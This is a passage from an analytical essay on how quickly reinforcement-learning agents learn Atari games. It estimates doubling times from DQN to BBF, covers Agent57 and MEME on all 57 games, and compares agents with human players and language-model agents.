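the same as Dorner's estimate for DQN's score, although his data ended three years earlier. The BBF paper's other figure for DQN's play, the probably mistaken 256 hours, would mean a 128-fold saving, or seven doublings of 14 months each.

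With the same two-hour budget, EfficientZero had come close to DQN's scores in late 2021, which implies a doubling time of only 9 months. In the LessWrong discussion, Dorner said the result was a bit more than he had expected that year, but not extremely off-trend.

The match with Dorner's 11 months is encouraging but only a rough check. Two endpoints give an average rate and can't show whether progress was steady, and using EfficientZero instead of BBF as the second endpoint changes the doubling time by two months. The scoring methods also differ. Dorner used the median over 57 games, the BBF comparison uses the interquartile mean over 55 games with sticky actions, and Ye and colleagues compared means and medians for EfficientZero on 26 games. It is also unclear whether DQN needed all of its 200 million frames. If 100 million were enough, the saving would be 250-fold and the doubling time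 12.4 months.

As the last example shows, though, a factor-of-two error in the saving changes the doubling time by little more than a month. The slow end of Dorner's range, 18 months per doubling, fits much worse. At that rate, an agent in May 2023 should have needed about 20 hours of play to match DQN, but BBF needed less than two.

### What the trend predicts for late 2026

Three and a half years, or 42 months, have passed since BBF. If the trend had continued from there, the 111 minutes of play that BBF needed would by now have fallen to

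111 / 2^(42/11) ≈ 8 minutes at 11 months per doubling, or

111 / 2^(42/18) ≈ 22 minutes at 18 months.

The slower rate's prediction depends heavily on the starting point. A doubling every 18 months from DQN in 2015 predicts about four hours of gameplay for late 2026, but BBF already needed less than that in 2023.

No published agent appears to have reached DQN's level in 8 or 22 minutes of play. The newest agent related to BBF, the ensemble in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026), still used two hours of play and improved only modestly on BBF. The agent in *NASDAQ* (June 2026) had an IQM of 42% after two hours, far below BBF's. Neither result looks like a 5-fold or 14-fold saving in frames.

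However, such a saving could easily go unnoticed, because papers follow Atari 100k in reporting scores after two hours and seldom report when an agent passed DQN. Measuring this would take little compute. Twenty-two minutes of play is 20,000 steps, a budget at which Schwarzer and colleagues have already suggested comparing agents. They estimate that training BBF on one game for twice that long, at a replay ratio of 2, takes an hour on half of an A100. Dorner wrote in 2021 that he should update his study soon, but no update seems to have followed.

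If nothing has improved on BBF since 2023, the 500-fold saving is spread over the 142 months from DQN to December 2026, which averages 16 months per doubling. The long-run doubling time for reaching DQN's score could therefore be as long as 16 months, even if 11 months was right up to 2023.

The exponential trend must eventually end. At 11 months per doubling, by about 2040 an agent would need only a single frame to match DQN. For one of the robot-control tasks, teaching a simulated figure to walk, Dorner's trend reaches a single sample within six and a half years of his study, around 2027. He thought this was most likely impossible and took it as a reason not to extrapolate very far.

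### Frames and computing

Dorner describes his rates as comparable to progress in deep learning generally. He compares them with a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, halved every 16 months over six years. The numbers are similar, but Dorner measures the number of frames used in training, while Hernandez and Brown measure computation. A method that needs half as many frames but twice the computation per frame would double efficiency by Dorner's measure and leave it unchanged by theirs.

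DQN made roughly 12.5 million learning updates on each game (50 million steps at a replay ratio of 0.25), while BBF makes 800,000 (100,000 steps at a ratio of 8). The number of updates therefore fell about 16-fold over 99 months, halving about every 25 months. Computation fell even more slowly, because each BBF update passes through a larger network. Between these two agents, progress was faster than in image recognition when measured in frames, but slower when measured in computation.

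The difference matters to anyone who uses such rates to study AI research itself. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses estimates of how strongly software efficiency responds to research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. If efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of effort, AI systems that do the research could keep speeding up their own progress. The estimates fall on both sides of this threshold, and the post warns that the underlying measures are very imperfect. For a given growth in research effort, replacing a doubling time of 11 months with one of 25 cuts the estimated response by more than half, which could move it below the threshold.

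## Testing a claim of human-level learning speed

"Human-level" can describe an agent's average score over many games, its score on every game, or how quickly it learns from its first minutes of play. EfficientZero and BBF reached human level on average across games after two hours of play. Other agents have beaten the human score on every game in a standard set of 57, but only after months of play or more. Nobody has shown that an agent without prior knowledge can learn as quickly as a person. The closest results come from agents that, like people, know a great deal before they start.

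### Passing the human score on every game

In 2023, Schwarzer and colleagues noted that no agent had reached human level on all 26 games of Atari 100k without far more than two hours of play. More play doesn't always help. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that DeepMind's agents MuZero and R2D2 passed the human score on 51 and 52 of 57 Atari games, but often learned nothing on the rest.

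They blame two features of the remaining games. In Skiing, the only reward comes at the end of the run and depends on the total time, with five seconds added for each missed gate, so the agent has to work out which early moves slowed it down. In Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge, the agent may need hundreds of actions to earn its first points.

Agent57 trains a family of 32 policies, or ways of playing, that differ in how much they explore. Policy number j tries to maximize

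game reward + βⱼ × novelty reward,

where a larger βⱼ means more exploration. The novelty reward is high when the current screen differs from those the agent has already seen in the same episode, and it fades quickly as the agent revisits them. A multiplier between 1 and 5 raises it further for screens that have been rare over the whole of training. Each policy also has its own discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999. By the rough measure 1 / (1 − discount), the most exploratory policies look 100 steps ahead (7 seconds) and the least exploratory 10,000 steps (11 minutes), which is long enough to connect a missed gate with the final time. At the start of each episode, a controller picks one of the policies, favoring those that have recently scored well but still trying the others.

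Agent57 was the first agent to pass the human score on all 57 games. DeepMind (2020) also plotted the 5th percentile of each agent's scores, roughly its third-worst game, and only Agent57 was above 100%. This took 78 billion frames:

78,000,000,000 ÷ 60 = 1.3 billion seconds ≈ 41 years.

The figure is so large partly because it is the number of frames needed on the slowest game. Agent57 also used its experience wastefully, since each recording trained only the policy that had produced it. Many copies of the game ran in parallel, so frames were quick to collect.

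Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, set out to reduce the number. Their agent, MEME, trains all of its policies on every recording and reuses recordings more often. Done naively, this makes training unstable, and they made four changes to prevent that:

- Agents usually compute their learning targets with an outdated copy of the network, which is stable but delays the effect of a newly found reward. MEME uses the current network. It skips an update if the estimate is already far from the old copy's and the update would push it further away.
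- The policies' rewards differ widely in size. MEME divides each policy's errors by their typical size, so that the largest ones don't dominate the training.
- The network is deeper, and it leaves out the normalization layers that deep networks normally rely on, because several common types made the agent worse.
- A separate output learns to imitate the choices that the value estimates imply. It changes gradually, whereas the action with the highest estimate can switch after a tiny update.

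MEME passed the human score on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. Compared with Agent57, the reduction in frames ranged from 9-fold on Road Runner to 721-fold on Skiing, with a median of 35-fold. The 200-fold figure in the paper's title compares each agent's slowest game, and these may be different games. Agent57 needed at most 78 billion frames on any game, so a 721-fold reduction means that MEME needed at most 108 million on Skiing, and the game that took it 390 million must be a different one.

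The two agents appeared 30 months apart, so the doubling time depends heavily on which saving one uses:

| Saving | Doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold (Road Runner) | 3.2 | 9.5 |
| 35-fold (median game) | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| 200-fold (all 57 games) | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 721-fold (Skiing) | 9.5 | 3.2 |

None of these is a trend. Agent57 was designed to pass every game, with little attention to how many frames it used, and MEME was built from Agent57 specifically to reduce that number. No agent before Agent57 had passed all 57 games, and none since MEME appears to have done so with less play. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023), which aimed at human world records, used a budget of 1 billion frames. If MEME still holds the record, spreading the 200-fold saving over the 81 months from March 2020 to December 2026 gives a doubling time of 10.6 months instead of 3.9.

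The hardest Atari games are still difficult for reinforcement learning agents. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) tests an agent called Wayfarer on ten of them. Wayfarer learns skills that each last many steps, and chooses between these skills and single actions. To find skills without using the game's score, it learns features that change slowly during play, because these tend to distinguish distant parts of the game, such as different rooms. It then trains one skill to increase each feature and another to decrease it. A countdown timer also changes slowly, but the agent can't control it, so an additional training task steers the features toward things the agent can control.

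In Private Eye, after only 6% of the training, one such skill led the character to a gun about 600 correct decisions away. Over five runs per game with sticky actions, Wayfarer's scores after 200 million frames had a mean of 54%, an IQM of 65% and a median of 69%, ahead of Rainbow and level with DreamerV3. However, no tested agent beat the human reference on five of the ten games, and none got a positive score in Pitfall!. MEME had passed human level on all ten games, but it used up to twice as many frames, collected from many copies of the game at once, while Wayfarer plays a single copy, as a person does.

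### How quickly people learn

The human reference scores come from a tester who had already practiced for two hours, so they don't measure learning in the first minutes of play. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recorded those minutes in *Human Learning in Atari* (2017). They recruited 127 people online and had each play one unfamiliar game for at least 15 minutes. The players knew only that the arrow keys and the space bar did something, and they could earn a bonus for high scores. The four games were Frostbite and Venture, on which people outscore a fully trained Double DQN, and Amidar and Stargunner, on which Double DQN outscores people.

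Players did better than random play within the first minute. On every game, they passed within a few minutes the score that Double DQN reached after 25 million frames, or 115 hours of play. They reached the tester's level within 15 minutes on three of the four games, and on Amidar they had made good progress toward it.

These curves somewhat overstate human performance, because each point is the best score a player had achieved so far, while the tester's score is an average over about 20 episodes. This can't explain the whole gap, though. After two hours of play, EfficientZero reaches 5% of the tester's level on Frostbite, and BBF reaches 14% on Amidar.

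Tsividis and colleagues then changed what new players knew about Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. One group saw a version with the animals blurred into featureless shapes. Another read the original manual, and a third watched 86 seconds of a fairly good player. The average scores in the first episode were:

| Condition | Players | Average score | 95% interval |
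|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71 | 356 | 167–545 |
| Blurred animals | 63 | 417 | 216–618 |
| Watched another player | 72 | 1,144 | 683–1,605 |
| Read the manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144–2,552 |

Being able to recognize the birds in Frostbite made no measurable difference. This is plausible because a real bird could be food or a threat, and few people would guess that the game's birds push the player around. Knowing the rules from the manual helped a great deal, whereas players without it needed about five minutes to reach 1,000 points. Tsividis and colleagues conclude that people learn quickly because they build a model of how the game works. The manual result supports this better than the video result does, because people who watched the video could have copied what they saw.

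### Is prior knowledge an unfair advantage?

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much players rely on what things look like. They built a platform game in the style of Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door, and redrew it in several ways without changing its layout. For each version they recruited 120 new players:

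| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space drawn like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as spikes drawn as ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space disguised, and every platform drawn differently | 7.6 | 14.8 |
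| Objects hidden among identical-looking decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

The most important assumptions were the general ones that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. With all the cues hidden, players moved almost at random, and so many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay.

Replacing the pictures with plain blocks more than doubled the time players took in this game, while blurring had no effect in Frostbite. This is probably because this game gives no points along the way, so the pictures are the only hint about the goal. Nearly all players of the original version fetched the key before trying the door, but only 42 of 120 did so with plain blocks.

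Dubey and colleagues also compared people with an agent on a simpler game. People needed about 3,000 inputs with the normal pictures and 6,500 with meaningless textures. The agent, which got a reward for curiosity, needed about 4 million in both cases.

One view is that such results are a reason not to compare agents with people at all. BBF starts from random weights and has to learn even to interpret images, while human players have spent years looking at objects and using ladders. Tsividis and colleagues call part of their own comparison unfair for this reason. The opposite view is that efficient learning consists of applying old knowledge to a new task, so an agent that can't do this is an inefficient learner, whatever the reason.

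Whether people are a fair benchmark depends on the purpose of the comparison. When comparing two learning algorithms, it makes sense to start both with no prior knowledge, and people are a poor benchmark because their speed depends on how the game is drawn. But a claim that an agent learns as quickly as a person is about the resulting speed, and a person's speed includes the benefit of prior knowledge. The missing visual cues explain only part of the gap. In the simpler game, people needed about 1,300 times fewer inputs than the agent with the normal pictures and 600 times fewer without them, although they kept their knowledge of gravity, controls and games in general.

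### Agents that know something before they play

If people can use prior knowledge in the comparison, agents should be allowed to use it too. Language models can now provide that knowledge, but using them makes frame counts hard to interpret, because the counts leave out the text and images the model learned from.

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested models that process both text and images on 20 games without any training on them. The models received the rules, and the game paused while they chose their moves. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average ranks, and random play ranked near the bottom, so the models had some skill from the start. However, they often misjudged which way an object was moving, and agents trained by reinforcement learning on a single game came first in 14 of the 16 games where such agents were included. Stronger models have come out since. In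 *TextAtari* (2025), three much smaller models played a text version of the games and scored below 10% of human performance in more than 90% of cases. Manuals and expert demonstrations more than doubled their scores on average, much as they had helped the players of Frostbite.

A language model can also write a program that plays the game. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a short Python program, receives a record of the program's play, and revises the code up to 20 times. One version for Pong moved the paddle to the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The model changed it to aim for where the ball would be five steps later, and the score rose from −8 to +18, out of a possible 21. Finding that program took 25,312 steps of play, which is 28 minutes if each step lasts four frames, or 7 minutes if each lasts one.

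That is close to human speed, but the model had a lot of help. Separate software turned each screen into a list of objects with their positions and velocities, so the model didn't have to learn to identify them from pixels. Its training data probably also included descriptions of Pong, and perhaps code for playing it. The reported scores are from the best episode of each run, although 72% of all episodes scored below the best program found so far. The method beat the standard agent PPO on all six games when PPO had 100,000 steps, but PPO learns poorly from so little play, and a comparison with BBF would be more informative.

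### Changed games and real time

Changing a familiar game is one way to separate learning from recall. In *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes*, Shindo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained agents on three Atari-style games, then made the games harder with faster monkeys, faster bombs or quicker oxygen loss. PPO's scores fell to 38–54% of their original level and recovered to 53–66% after some practice on the changed games. The scores of a second agent, which plays by explicit rules that a language model edits, fell to 61–71% and recovered to 86–94% with the same practice.

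Explicit rules therefore seem easier to repair than a trained network. But faster bombs make a game harder for anyone, and without human players for comparison, one can't tell how much of the initial drop reflects poor adaptation. The test also covered only three games.

Emulators give agents another advantage because the game pauses while they choose actions and learn. BBF, for example, takes ten hours to run two hours of play. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage with a robot that watches a screen through a camera and moves a real joystick. Excluding the time the network needs to choose an action, the robot's delay from image to movement is about 165 milliseconds, similar to a person's reaction time. The robot learned all six games tested, in five and a half hours each.

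Javed and colleagues did not compare the agent with people, so the result shows that learning in real time is possible but does not establish that it is fast. The trained networks also transferred poorly to a second robot of identical design, with scores falling on every game. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. The agent improved again on the two games where the researchers let it continue learning on the new robot.

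### The 20-minute milestone

A 2016 survey of machine learning researchers included a precise-sounding test of learning speed. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an AI had to beat human novices on half of the Atari games after training on just 20 minutes of play, with "no game specific knowledge". The median forecast among the 33 people who answered was 6.6 years, or around 2023.

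Twenty minutes is 72,000 frames, or 18,000 steps, less than a fifth of the Atari 100k budget. Whether current agents pass depends mostly on what "novice" means, which the survey did not define. If a novice is someone with the same 20 minutes of practice, the standard is high, since players in the study by Tsividis and colleagues reached the tester's level on three of four games in less time. BBF would almost certainly fail, because it beats the tester on only 12 of 26 games after two hours, and those 26 are easier for agents than Atari as a whole. If a novice is someone playing for the first time, the standard is far lower, and BBF or EfficientZero might already meet it.

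The condition about game-specific knowledge is just as unclear for language models. The survey explicitly allowed training on other games for another milestone, playing a random computer game like a novice after ten minutes, but did not mention it for the 20-minute milestone. A model trained on Pong strategy guides arguably breaks the condition, even if it has never played the game.

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, judged in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* that nobody had met the milestone by February 2023. It counted only public results, although the survey had asked when a task would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it tried. Such choices can decide the verdict, and assessments differ on another of the survey's milestones, AI beating professional testers on all Atari games. *Forecasting AI Progress*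 (2022) counts it as achieved by Agent57, AI Impacts' *Atari early* considers it more likely than not to be feasible, and Rethink Priorities lists it as not achieved.

Testing the 20-minute milestone would mean training BBF for 18,000 steps, a fraction of a normal run, and recruiting novices online for a few dollars each. But there are no average novice scores for all the games after a fixed amount of practice. Tsividis and colleagues covered four games and recorded each player's best score.
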